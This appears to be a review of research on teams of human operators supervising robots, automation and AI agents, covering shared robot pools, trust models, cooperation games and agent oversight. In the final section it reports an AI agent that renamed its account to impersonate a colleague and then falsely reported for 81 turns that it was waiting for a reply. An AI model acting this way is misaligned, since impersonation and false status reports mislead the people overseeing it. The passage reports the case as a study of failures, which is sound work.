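Researchers at Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon compared the two arrangements using pairs of operators and 24 simulated robots that searched for victims. In the first experiment, *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (2009), operators had to plan the robots' routes. Pairs with 12 robots each did marginally better than pairs who shared all 24, searching a larger area but finding no more victims.

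This is a hard test for pooling, because a shared queue saves time by giving work to idle operators, and these operators were probably seldom idle. Earlier experiments had shown that 12 such robots were at or above the limit of what one person could handle.

*Teams for Teams* (2010) added a condition in which the robots planned their own routes. This improved performance, but the effects of assigning or sharing robots were "equivocal". Later summaries of this work differ. A 2021 paper on communication between operators cites it as showing that performance drops when people share robots, a stronger claim than the original conclusion. Gao and colleagues say the journal article, *Process and performance in human-robot teams* (2011), found no significant difference in performance and slightly lower workload with sharing.

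Wang and colleagues looked more closely at the 30 pairs who shared robots. Nobody had told them how to divide the work. Eleven pairs controlled all the robots jointly, 12 split them into two groups, and seven mixed the two approaches. The pairs with joint control found more victims and marked their positions more accurately than those that split the robots, but they also missed more of the victims that appeared on camera.

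Much of this difference may come from the robots. Eight of the 11 joint pairs had automatic route planning, compared with three of the 12 split pairs, and automatic planning by itself had the same three effects:

| Average per pair | Operators plan routes | Robots plan routes |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found | 12.3 | 15.9 |
| Error in marked position | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Victims missed on camera | 43 | 70 |

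In an analysis that included both factors, the number of victims per square metre still depended on the pairs' strategy. This is better evidence for joint control, but the pairs chose their own strategies, and people who worked well together may have been more willing to share.

Sharing robots also led operators to repeat work. Operators later deleted nearly half of the marks they made in the shared pool, compared with about 16% when each had their own robots.

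### Helping a colleague who falls behind

Fei Gao, who also modelled underload, ran a similar comparison with colleagues, using 24 pairs and robots that planned their own routes. Each pair worked for three 25-minute sessions. The way people worked differed significantly between the arrangements, but the numbers of victims found, victims missed and errors did not.

| Average per session | 12 robots each | 24 robots shared |
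|---|---|---|
| Time spent driving robots by hand | 1,167 s | 1,055 s |
| Time spent talking | 53 s | 178 s |
| Marks deleted | 6.0 | 8.3 |

The difference in deletions was not statistically significant. Among pairs who shared robots, those who talked more made fewer errors, so some of the deletions may have been useful corrections.

Workload ratings were lower with sharing. The higher rating in each pair fell, while the lower one did not change significantly. The two people's victim counts also differed more when they shared. Gao and colleagues interpret this as backup behaviour, in which the more capable operator takes on extra work to keep the other from being overloaded. But the counts would also be unequal if one person made less effort.

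They simulated both possibilities. When one operator took up to six times as long on each task, that operator was busy about three times as long as the colleague if each had their own robots, but only about one and a half times as long if they shared a pool. When one operator sometimes ignored the queue for five seconds at a time, the colleague picked up the extra work if they shared a pool. Separate robots then divided the work more fairly if requests came evenly from both halves of the fleet, but pooling still balanced it better if most requests came from one half.

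### Two people on the same job

Operators can also have their own units but share the jobs. Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015), in *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, studied teams of three operators with nine simulated vehicles. A scout vehicle had to identify each unknown contact that appeared on a map, and then a second vehicle had to deliver aid to it or neutralise it.

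In some sessions, operators were specialists who each ran all three vehicles of one type. In others, teams were flexible: each operator had one vehicle of every type and could take any job. The specialists were faster overall, but the flexible teams did better when contacts arrived in bursts. Flexible teams also sent several vehicles to the same contact more often, 16.7 times per session compared with 9.8. One operator made four vehicle assignments, all to contacts that teammates had already claimed, and then had three idle vehicles while another contact waited for help.

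A second experiment, with 24 flexible teams, tested two displays that showed which jobs were taken. One turned claimed contacts white on the map, and the other listed the unclaimed ones.

| | No aid | White icons | List | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to deal with a contact | 292 s | 277 s | 262 s | 242 s |
| Chat messages | 13.8 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 49.8 | 47.8 | 47.5 | 45.9 |

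The white icons greatly reduced duplicated assignments, while the list alone hardly did. But average times were shorter with the list than with the icons, so duplication was probably not the only source of delay. Participants said the list was most useful for noticing new contacts and checking whether they had forgotten any, which suggests that some jobs had waited because everyone overlooked them.

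At the delivery desk, a mark showing that Ben is helping Robot 2 would stop Ana from opening it too. A similar list for silent failures would show how long ago anyone last looked at each robot.

### When a second operator adds little

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010), in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, compared people working alone with pairs who shared the same robots. Sixteen participants worked alone, and 32 worked in pairs of friends or married couples. All of them searched simulated buildings for bombs with six bomb-sniffing robots, and some also had eight robots that cleared mines outdoors. The bomb robots needed close control, but the mine robots could search an area by themselves once an operator had drawn it.

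| First 20 minutes | One operator | Pair, total | Pair, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs found, bomb robots only | 5 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Robots in use, bomb robots only | 3.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Mines found, both types of robot | 28 | 30.5 | 15.3 |

Whetten and colleagues attribute the small gain in bombs found to task saturation, the point at which more robots no longer help. There were only five buildings to search, so a second operator could not speed up the work much.

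They attribute the mine results to task diffusion, in which the remaining work becomes harder and less relevant as the job goes on. Most of the 65 mines were near the entrances, where they blocked the bomb robots. Once operators had cleared those, the rest were harder to find and mattered less.

Both explanations are plausible, but poor coordination would also limit what the second person adds. Repeating the experiment with 20 buildings would help separate saturation from poor coordination, because a larger task should remove only the saturation.

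The second operator did make the work easier. In the version with mines, people in pairs answered 42% more questions in a secondary task and rated time pressure 27% lower. Whetten and colleagues conclude that running fewer robots per person does not always reduce performance. This is true of the pair as a whole, which found slightly more mines than one person working alone, but each member's share was little more than half of what the lone operator found.

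### Specialising

Many pairs divided the work by type of robot. On average, the person who found more mines in a pair found 26, and the other found four. Pairs that split the mine robots more unevenly found more mines, with a correlation of 0.89. For bombs, the correlation was close to zero.

The measure exaggerates the benefit of specialising. It is the difference in how many mine robots the two people ran. If one person runs six and the other none, the pair scores 6. If one runs two and the other none, the pair scores 2, although it has divided the work just as completely. Pairs that used more mine robots would therefore tend to have higher scores and find more mines, whether or not specialising helped. There were also only eight such pairs.

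### The case for spare capacity

Because people in pairs seemed to have time to spare, Whetten and colleagues simulated how operators could use it. In their model, a robot's performance rises steadily while the operator works with it and falls steadily while the operator neglects it. An operator at full capacity returns to each robot only when its performance has fallen to the minimum. An operator with fewer robots can return sooner and raise performance further.

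Total performance was highest when operators left half of their capacity free. Two operators with five robots each outperformed one fully occupied operator with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20% to account for communication.

The settings largely explain these results, because under them five robots will easily outperform ten. With ten robots, a fully occupied operator gives each one a tenth of the cycle. Performance rises from zero to 10% of its maximum in that time and then falls back, so each robot averages 5%. With five robots, each one can get a fifth of the cycle. Performance then rises more than it falls, and reaches the maximum within about nine cycles.

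A delivery robot that is already running well gains little from extra attention, so half is not a target for real desks. Whetten and colleagues say that the best amount of spare capacity depends on their model's assumptions, and that the model omits errors and the effects of switching between robots. The stronger reason to leave operators some free time is that they need it to check for silent failures and help a colleague during a rush.

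### Talking and watching each other's actions

Operators who share robots can coordinate by talking or through what their displays show. Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared these methods in *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021). In their study, 18 students worked in pairs to move six objects with nine real robots. Each student used a tablet that overlaid controls on the camera view.

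Every pair played four games of up to eight minutes each. In one game they could not communicate. In another they could talk and gesture, which the researchers call direct communication. In a third they could communicate only indirectly, through tablets that showed each person the other's actions in real time, kept a log of recent commands and let a person lock an object for later use. In the fourth, mixed condition, they could communicate both directly and indirectly.

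| Measure | Ranking, highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Amount and quality of information (awareness) | mixed, direct, indirect, none |
| Understanding the teammate's intentions | direct, mixed, indirect, none |
| Understanding the teammate's actions | mixed, direct, indirect, none |
| Predictability and reliability of the system (trust) | mixed, indirect, direct, none |
| Workload | no significant difference |
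| Points scored | no significant difference |

Talking was best for learning what the other person intended. Trust in the system was higher with the display, though the difference in overall trust was only marginally significant. A display can show Ana that a robot has stopped because Ben moved it, when she might otherwise assume a fault.

The published preference scores imply that all 18 participants ranked mixed communication first and no communication last, and that 13 ranked talking above the display alone. Patel and colleagues suggest that novices talk because they are not yet used to the display, and that experienced operators would talk less.

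The study is weaker evidence about performance. Scores rose from one game to the next as people learned the task, which could have hidden differences between the conditions. With 27 measures, one or two might also appear significant by chance.

### Handing a robot over

In a shared pool, control of a robot can pass from one person to another in the middle of a job. Palanque's *A Groupware and Automation Design Perspective on HumanS-AutomationS Teaming* offers useful terms for this but no data. A control transition is a change in who controls something. Authority is the power to limit what others do with it, and responsibility is accountability for the result. These can belong to different people, and someone may give up control without deciding who has it next.

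Suppose Ben takes a break while he is driving Robot 2 around a barrier. If he just lets go of the joystick, the robot has no driver, and Ana may assume that he is still helping it. A good hand-over would require her to accept the robot before he lets go.

The software in both Whetten's and Patel's experiments followed whichever command arrived last, so one operator could cancel another's work without realising it. A lock prevents this, but the robot may be stuck if an operator leaves without releasing the lock. In Gao and colleagues' search task, both displays showed when someone was driving a robot by hand. If the two people wanted the same robot, they had to talk about it.

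Operators may not meet at a change of shift, so the hand-over depends on a written record. Robot 4's status light shows the next operator that the robot is working now, but not that it took the wrong street twice last week, which is part of why the first operator distrusts it. If the record omits those errors, the new operator may check Robot 4 too rarely.

### Trust based on a colleague's report

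*TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023), short for "trust inference and propagation", models how trust passes between operators. In the model, an operator has direct experience of a robot from working with it and indirect experience from being told how far another operator trusts it.

The part for direct experience builds on Guo and Yang's model for a single operator, *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020). Ana keeps a running total of good experience, a, and bad experience, b, for each robot. Her expected trust is:

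trust = a / (a + b)

The trust she reports varies around this value according to a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If a robot succeeds in a fraction p of its tasks while she works with it, the totals become:

new a = a + s × p

new b = b + f × (1 − p)

Here s and f are how strongly she responds to success and failure. When Ben reports his trust, she compares it with her own. If his is higher, she adds to the good experience:

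new a = a + s′ × (her trust in Ben) × (Ben's trust − her trust)

If his is lower, she adds to the bad experience:

new b = b + f′ × (her trust in Ben) × (her trust − Ben's trust)

The rates s′ and f′ apply only to reports. For example, suppose Ana starts with a = 6 and b = 4 for Robot 4, so her trust in it is 0.60. Let s and f both be 2, s′ and f′ both be 5, and her trust in Ben be 0.8. Each row below starts from these values.

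| What happens | a | b | Ana's trust in Robot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees it succeed on 9 of 10 tasks | 7.8 | 4.2 | 0.65 |
| Ben reports trust of 0.9 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 0.64 |
| Ben reports 0.9, but her trust in him is only 0.4 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.62 |
| Ben reports 0.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.54 |
| Ben reports 0.6 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.60 |

In the last row, Ben agrees with Ana and nothing changes, although confirmation from a second person should make her more certain. The model also counts repeated reports as new experience. If Ben says 0.9 again the next day without having used Robot 4 since, Ana's trust rises from 0.64 to 0.67.

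### Testing the model

Guo and colleagues tested the model with 15 pairs of people and two simulated drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, the computer randomly gave one drone to each person. Each person had three seconds to look for threats at each of ten locations, while their drone highlighted anything it had detected. A screen then showed each person how many correct choices they and their drone had made.

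After each session, people rated the drone they had just used and sent that rating to their partner. They then rated the partner's drone and the partner. Bonuses depended on the pair's joint score, which gave people a reason to be honest, and the model assumes that they were.

The researchers compared the full model with a version that used only direct experience. The full model had a smaller typical error, on the scale from 0 to 1, for both drones.

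| | Direct experience only | Direct and indirect experience |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate drone | 0.085 | 0.057 |
| 60% accurate drone | 0.107 | 0.082 |

The improvement was statistically significant, but the comparison favours the full model. The full model has six adjustable values for each person and drone, while the simpler one has four, and the researchers measured both models' errors on the same ratings they used to fit them. The simpler model also cannot change a person's trust in a drone during a session when the partner has that drone. Any change in that trust therefore adds to the model's error, even if the person's own drone caused it, as in system-wide trust. Hiding the partner's rating in some sessions would show how much of the change comes from seeing that rating.

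The model also fitted some people poorly because their trust swung up and down. Later work has also studied how to decide who does which task. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) notes that very little research has examined trust in teams of several people and several robots, sometimes of different kinds.

If trust spreads through reports, it can weaken the redundant observer advantage. Suppose Ben has not noticed Robot 4's wrong turns and tells Ana that it is reliable. She may then check it less often and become less likely to catch what he missed. If Ben instead told her what he had checked and when, she could avoid repeating his work without having to adopt his opinion.

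## Operators who each have their own automation and must cooperate

Ana and Ben work for the same company, so both benefit whenever one of the ten robots is running. Operators at different companies can depend on each other without having a common goal. Each then has to judge the other operator as well as the automation, often from the results alone.

Gao, Lee and Zhang modelled this situation in *A dynamic model of interaction between reliance on automation and cooperation in multi-operator multi-automation situations* (2006). In the model, the managers of two manufacturers that supply one retailer each decide repeatedly whether to rely on automation. The model of this decision builds on Gao and Lee's equations for trust and self-confidence. The managers also play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by competing but both do better if they cooperate.

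*Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (Chiou, 2016) contrasts the prisoner's dilemma with a coordination game, in which the players want the same combinations of actions and only have to arrange them. Ana and Ben have a coordination problem when they both open Robot 2, and a mark on the display solves it. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating requires trust because each player could gain at the other's expense.

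### A prisoner's dilemma between two factories

The figures in this example are illustrative and do not come from the model. Suppose Cara and Dev each manage a factory and have each agreed to send the retailer 50 pallets a week. A manager who sends 50 is cooperating, and one who sends 70 is competing, because the retailer then buys less from the other factory. The table shows their weekly profits in thousands of pounds, with Cara's first.

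| | Dev cooperates | Dev competes |
|---|---|---|
| Cara cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Cara competes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cara earns more that week by competing, whether Dev cooperates (5 instead of 3) or competes (1 instead of 0). The same is true for Dev. If both therefore compete, each earns 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had cooperated.

Repeating the game gives Cara and Dev a reason to cooperate. Competing gains Cara an extra 2 this week, but if Dev responds by competing every week after that, she loses at least 2 in each of those weeks. A well-known strategy is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

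### When a fault looks like a decision to compete

In Gao, Lee and Zhang's model, cooperation can break down even though neither manager set out to end it. One manager relies on faulty automation, which produces a bad result. The other mistakes this for deliberate competition and starts competing.

Suppose Cara's planning software develops a fault in week 2 and ships 70 pallets. Dev sees the 70 pallets but not the fault. Both managers play tit for tat, and a faulty shipment affects profits in the same way as a deliberate one.

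| Week | One-week fault: Cara | One-week fault: Dev | Two-week fault: Cara | Two-week fault: Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 | fault | cooperates | fault | cooperates |
| 3 | cooperates | competes | fault | competes |
| 4 | competes | cooperates | competes | competes |
| 5 | cooperates | competes | competes | competes |
| Profit over ten weeks | 28 | 23 | 16 | 11 |

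After a one-week fault, the managers take turns retaliating, and each retaliation provokes the next. After a two-week fault, they compete every week from then on. Without any fault, each would have earned 30 over the ten weeks.

Cara's reliance on her software therefore affects more than her own factory. If she trusts it too much to take over after the first bad week, a second bad week locks both managers into competition. Trust in automation may also be sensitive to small events. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee question the usual assumption that teammates' trust converges over time, and contrast convergence with behaviour in which small disturbances lead trust to different endpoints.

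### Forgiving a fault

If Dev knew about the two-week fault, he could keep cooperating through it. He would earn nothing in those two weeks, but 24 over the ten weeks instead of 11. Cara would earn 34, more than she would have earned without a fault, so she has a reason to blame faults that never happened. Dev should therefore want to see the software's log before he accepts her explanation.

The managers could also avoid the breakdown without sharing information, by retaliating only after two competitive weeks in a row. They would then overlook a one-week fault. After a two-week fault, Dev would retaliate once, Cara would let it pass, and both would be cooperating again by week 5. But a manager who understood this rule could compete every other week and never face retaliation. Information about the automation is more useful than this rule because it lets Dev excuse a fault without excusing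 a rival who competes on purpose.

### Why information helps most during recovery

In Gao, Lee and Zhang's simulations, sharing information helped most while the automation was recovering from a fault. The single-operator equations suggest why. In the earlier example of Robot 2's repair, the operator took over at the same step whether or not they could see how well the automation was working while they weren't using it. After the repair, an operator who could see the improvement returned to automatic control at step 25, while one who could not returned at step 91.

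Cara is in a similar position once she starts planning by hand. While she was using the faulty software, she could see its bad results herself, so a report from someone else would have added little. After she stops, she has no results of her own to show whether it has improved. If Dev uses the same software and shares his results, she can learn about the recovery much sooner. She would learn little from his results if his factory used different software, or if the fault was in her own data.

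Recovery is also when information can help cooperation most. During the fault, information can explain Cara's shipments to Dev but cannot prevent them. Once the software works again, the two managers may still be competing only because of what each believes about the other.

A breakdown in cooperation could prolong itself. Managers who see each other as rivals have little reason to share software logs, so each would take longer to find out that the automation had recovered. Managers who had stopped using it would take the longest.

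This account assumes that faults can damage cooperation between managers who would prefer to cooperate. It also assumes that shared information helps managers rely on automation when it is working well and take over when it is not, and that this information keeps them from mistaking a fault for a decision to compete.

### Sharing forecasts with another user

Gao and Lee's *Effect of Shared Information on Trust and Reliance*, an experiment from the same year, tested whether shared information improves reliance. They chose demand forecasting because forecasting mistakes can be expensive. Citing press reports, they attribute $2.2 billion of wasted inventory at Cisco to over-reliance on a forecasting tool, and say that Nike relied too heavily on a forecasting system when it ordered $90 million of shoes.

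Twenty-four engineering students each forecast demand in 75 trials. In each trial, the student studied past demand and three factors that influenced it, and made an initial forecast. The student then chose one of two forecasting models, saw its forecast and entered a final forecast. The factor model used the three factors and was more reliable when demand changed dramatically. The time series model used past demand and was more reliable when demand changed smoothly. Overall, the two models were equally reliable. Students earned a bonus for each final forecast that was at least 90% accurate.

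After each trial, the screen also showed half of the students the forecast that another user had selected. This user was a computer program that alternated between the two models.

The results below come from the 60 trials in which one model was more reliable than the other.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Chose the better model, dramatic changes in demand | 71% |
| Chose the better model, smooth changes in demand | 60% |
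| Chose the better model, overall | 65.5% |
| Accuracy of initial forecasts | 77% |
| Accuracy of final forecasts | 86% |
| Accuracy if students had always chosen the better model and adopted its forecast | 95% |

Students choosing at random would have picked the better model half the time. Sharing did not significantly affect how often students chose the better model, how accurate their final forecasts were or how much they trusted either model.

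Sharing did make students' choices follow their trust more closely. Students rated their trust in each model from 0 to 10. For each extra point of trust in the factor model over the time series model, the share of students choosing the factor model rose by 11 percentage points with sharing and 6 without. If a group trusted the factor model two points more, about 76% would choose it with sharing and 66% without.

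Following trust more closely makes choices more consistent, but it improves them only if trust is accurate. Students' choices were almost unrelated to how well the models had done on the previous trial, and their trust also depended on which model had failed first. They rated the factor model at 6.6 if the time series model did badly first, but at 4.9 if the factor model did. This fits the simulations of remembered experience, in which early failures had a lasting effect.

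### Why seeing more failures lowered compliance

After choosing a model, students still had to decide how far to move towards its forecast. Gao and Lee measured this compliance as follows, where the vertical bars mean the size of a difference regardless of its sign:

compliance = (|final − initial| − |final − model|) / |model − initial|

Suppose a student's initial forecast is 100 and the model's is 140. Compliance is 1 if the student's final forecast is 140, 0 if it is 120 and −1 if it stays at 100. The average in the experiment was about 0.3, which corresponds to a final forecast of 126, roughly two thirds of the way from the student's initial forecast to the model's.

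Sharing lowered compliance, mainly in the first half of the experiment, when demand was changing sharply. In interviews afterwards, students said seeing bad forecasts through sharing made them realise the models could be quite wrong. They then relied more on their own initial forecasts, even though they had also seen the models do well.

The way students saw these bad forecasts made the models look worse than they were. The simulated user showed a student a new forecast only when it chose the other model, which would happen in about half of the trials. Since students chose the better model 65.5% of the time, sharing would add a forecast from the worse model in about 33% of trials and one from the better model in about 17%. If a student always chose the better model, every new forecast would come from the worse one.

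Those forecasts were evidence that the student had chosen well, and so a reason to adopt the chosen model's forecast, but students gave it less weight. This resembles the spread of distrust between gauges, where one unreliable aid lowered compliance with the others. Students might have drawn the right conclusion more easily from a display comparing the two models' recent errors than from a graph with one more forecast on it.

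Gao and Lee conclude that sharing information may improve reliance when people trust automation too much, but not when they trust it too little. The experiment supports the claim about too little trust better than the claim about too much, because the students generally gave the better model too little weight and no group clearly gave it too much.

The experiment also bears on the prediction about recovery, because the better-performing model changed between blocks of 15 trials. A student who had given up on the time series model could learn from the simulated user that it was performing well again. Sharing still did not significantly improve students' choices. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, since students could check either model by selecting it in the next trial. Gao and Lee also averaged over whole blocks, which could hide a slightly faster return to the recovered model.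 With only 12 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

The experiment does not test cooperation. Each student's bonus depended only on that student's own accuracy, so the simulated user could neither help nor harm anyone. The simulated user followed a fixed pattern regardless of what students did. Students had no reason to wonder about its intentions, and a bad forecast could not provoke them to retaliate.

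### Lending staff to an automated partner

Chiou studied a task in which the partner's behaviour did affect the participant. In two experiments, which Chiou also published with John Lee in 2016, participants scheduled patients and staff at a simulated hospital while an automated agent ran the hospital next door. Each hospital had six rooms but began with three nurses, and every patient needed a nurse, so a participant could fill all six rooms only by borrowing nurses from the agent.

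In each eight-minute trial, the participant had a busy period and a quiet one, and the agent was busy when the participant was not. Lending spare staff therefore helped the two hospitals treat more patients in total, but the lender risked not getting the staff back in time.

Every participant worked with two versions of the agent. The high-cooperation agent requested only staff the participant had free, and it granted between 50% and 100% of the participant's requests, depending on how many of its own patients were waiting. The low-cooperation agent requested staff whenever it needed them and granted between 0% and 50% of the participant's requests.

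In the first experiment, 36 people began each trial with the quiet period. The table counts only requests for staff who were available.

| Share of requests granted | High-cooperation agent | Low-cooperation agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent granted the participant's requests | 54% | 28% |
| Participant granted the agent's requests | 36% | 23% |

Participants also granted fewer requests in total to the low-cooperation agent, although it made more requests. The two hospitals together treated slightly more patients when the agent was cooperative.

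These results suggest that people return a partner's cooperation, but the task could produce some of the same pattern. A participant who receives more staff has more to lend. The low-cooperation agent was also more likely to ask at a bad moment, so participants may have refused because of the timing rather than to punish a selfish partner. Chiou acknowledges that the experiments can't separate people's social response from the effects of the task.

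Chiou also compared the number of staff that participants gave with the number they received. In the first experiment, participants were more helpful to the high-cooperation agent than to the low-cooperation agent, but gave it about 19% fewer staff than it had given them. They gave the low-cooperation agent about 10% more staff than it had given them.

### Overload that could pass for selfishness

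In the second experiment, with another 36 people, each trial began with the busy period. Joint performance was again better with the high-cooperation agent. But participants were slow to ask for help, and their requests peaked only towards the end of the busy period. They carried a backlog of patients into their quiet period, when they were still using staff that the agent needed.

A human manager at the other hospital could easily have mistaken this for hoarding, but participants were fairly willing to lend when the agent asked. Their main mistake was to concentrate on their own hospital and ask for help too late. A bad result can therefore come from a partner's workload as well as from faulty automation. The display showed participants only a colour for the length of the agent's queue. A similar signal between Cara and Dev would help each tell whether the other is overloaded or unwilling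 to help.

### When the partner's consideration goes unnoticed

Chiou then removed requests from the task. Fifty new participants could only give staff to the agent and wait for it to give some back. Half of them worked with a high-cooperation agent, which gave them the kind of staff they had run out of. The other half worked with a low-cooperation agent, which noticed when they had run out but gave them spare staff at random.

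Joint scores did not differ significantly between the agents. Participants gave the high-cooperation agent about 5% to 6% more staff than it gave them, and gave the low-cooperation agent 13% to 18% more. Much of this extra giving happened during the participants' own busy period, when they should have been keeping staff. They seem to have been sending back people they could not use.

In interviews afterwards, participants did not seem to recognise that the high-cooperation agent was choosing staff to meet their needs. It did this partly by not sending people who would be in the way, which is hard to notice. Cara and Dev face the same difficulty, because a single shipment of 70 pallets attracts attention but keeping to 50 does not.

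Together, the hospitals treated an average of 36.0 patients in the trials with gifts, compared with 32.6 in the comparable trials with requests. Chiou also changed the interface and made the agent decide faster, so the improvement may not come from the gifts. For practical systems, Chiou suggests letting each side both ask for what it needs and offer what it can spare.

### What a direct test would need

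In the hospital task, the two sides' interests rarely conflicted, because one had spare staff when the other was short. Participants were also told throughout to treat as many patients as possible. The task was therefore much closer to a coordination game than to a prisoner's dilemma. The low-cooperation agent was designed to behave selfishly, so participants who thought it selfish were right, whereas the breakdown in Gao, Lee and Zhang's model requires someone to misjudge a well-meaning partner.

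*The influence of automation and culture on human cooperation* studies social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, and tentatively concludes that an automated system can lead people to cooperate more. Its Chinese participants divided their choices more evenly between cooperation and betrayal than participants in similar studies abroad, many of whom always did one or the other. The paper attributes this to culture, but a comparison between separate studies cannot rule out other differences. Its finding about automation also concerns systems that influence people's choices, which differ from systems whose faults make one person misjudge another.

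A direct test would need pairs of people with linked payoffs, each using automation that sometimes failed. Some pairs would see only each other's results, while others would also see whether their partner was using automation and whether it was working. After each round, the experimenter would ask people whether they thought their partner had meant to compete. If the model is right, pairs who saw only results would mistake more faults for competition and stop cooperating sooner. The experiment should also include pairs who could report faults in their own words, because Cara profits from her software's mistakes, which gives Dev a good reason not to believe her.

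## Supervising several AI agents at once

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code. Programmers and office workers often run several at a time, which makes their job much like that of the operator at the delivery desk. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists attention allocation as the concern that agents add to overseeing software, which used to mean mainly issuing commands.

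### From instruction to review

Suppose Ella, a programmer, spends three minutes telling an agent to fix a fault in an online shop's checkout. The agent works for 20 minutes. It asks one question, which takes her a minute to answer, and when it finishes she spends eight minutes reviewing its changes. Interaction time is therefore 12 minutes per task, and neglect time is 20 minutes. Wait time is any time the agent spends waiting for an answer or a review while Ella is busy with another agent.

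Her fan-out is 20/12 + 1 = 2.7 by the basic formula. Two agents leave her some free time, and three are slightly too many.

Neglect time ends when the agent needs Ella, even if the agent keeps working. If it misunderstands the fault after five minutes and spends the next 15 rewriting the wrong file, its neglect time was five minutes. A stuck robot stands still, but this agent keeps producing work that Ella has to read and throw away.

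Once Ella is fully busy, faster agents don't help her finish more tasks. If a new model does the same work in ten minutes, her fan-out falls to 1.8, and she still finishes at most five tasks an hour because each one takes 12 minutes of her own time. To get more done, she has to write shorter instructions, answer fewer questions or review faster.

Real sessions follow a similar pattern. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four turns. On average, each prompt led to about ten actions and about 2,400 words of output, though some prompts led to over 100 actions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, so much of what they had to judge afterwards was the agent's own choices.

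### Longer runs mean longer reviews

The delivery operator needed 15 seconds to free a robot, however long it had been running, but Ella's reviews take longer when an agent has done more work. Suppose she needs four minutes to review every ten minutes of an agent's work, and the instruction and question still take four minutes per task.

| Agent works alone for | Review | Interaction time | Fan-out | Fan-out if every review took 8 minutes |
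|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 8 min | 12 min | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 hour | 24 min | 28 min | 3.1 | 6 |
| 4 hours | 96 min | 100 min | 3.4 | 21 |

Under these assumptions, fan-out never exceeds 3.5, even if the agents can work alone for days. Halving the review time would raise that limit to 6. The assumptions are too pessimistic for tasks where a long search ends in a short answer, such as a one-line fix that Ella can check in a minute.

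*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) estimates how long Anthropic's employees would need to read everything their agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute.

| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
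|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of the agents' output. Much of it is probably intermediate steps, so nobody needs to read it all, but the operator has to choose what to read. On a dial, a pointer near its limit shows the operator what to check again soon, whereas fluent text may give no sign of which paragraph is wrong.

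### Errors that start early and surface late

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Like Robot 4's green light, this status would have hidden the problem from an operator who glanced at it, because waiting for a colleague looks normal.

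The researchers then traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were trying to answer benchmark questions. The median error began 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before an error became visible was 67% of the run. In an hour-long task, that would mean an error that began after about 11 minutes and became visible about 40 minutes later.

In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response fixed it. Wang and colleagues judge that a separate AI reviewer reading the unused evidence could have caught many of these errors. Such a reviewer would turn some silent failures into requests for the operator's help, but the researchers did not test how many errors it would catch or how many false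 alarms it would raise.

These figures describe how failures develop, not how often agents fail, because the researchers chose only failed runs. An AI model, Claude, annotated the runs. In 37 of the 88 runs with a human label for the decisive mistake, Claude placed the origin earlier than the label. Both can be right, because Claude marked where the error began, while the human label marks the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

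### Ability that varies with the task

An agent can be excellent at one job and poor at the next, so Ella can infer little from its good record on checkout faults about whether it can redesign a database. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' three-task experiment tended to carry their opinion of an AI from one task to another. If Ella did the same, she would check the database work too rarely.

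Her agents may also be copies of the same model, so they can share faults, as robots with the same map update do. If one copy misreads the shop's tax rules, she has good reason to check any other copy that is working on tax. She will therefore learn more from a record for each kind of task than from a record for each agent.

An agent's time horizon is a popular measure of ability, but it can mislead operators about neglect time. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the agent completes half the time. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that this differs from how long an agent can safely remain unattended. An agent with a ten-hour horizon might finish a task that would take a person ten hours in 20 minutes, and it would fail at half of such tasks.

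According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), AI raises productivity most on complex work, which also requires the most human oversight.

The operator's knowledge also matters. In the Claude Code data, an AI model rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, so an experienced engineer could count as a beginner in an unfamiliar programming language. A session counts as a verified success if it achieved its aim and left hard evidence, such as passing tests.

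| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Agent actions per prompt | 5 | 12 |
| Words of output per prompt | 600 | 3,200 |
| Verified success in sessions that ran into trouble | 4% | 15% |

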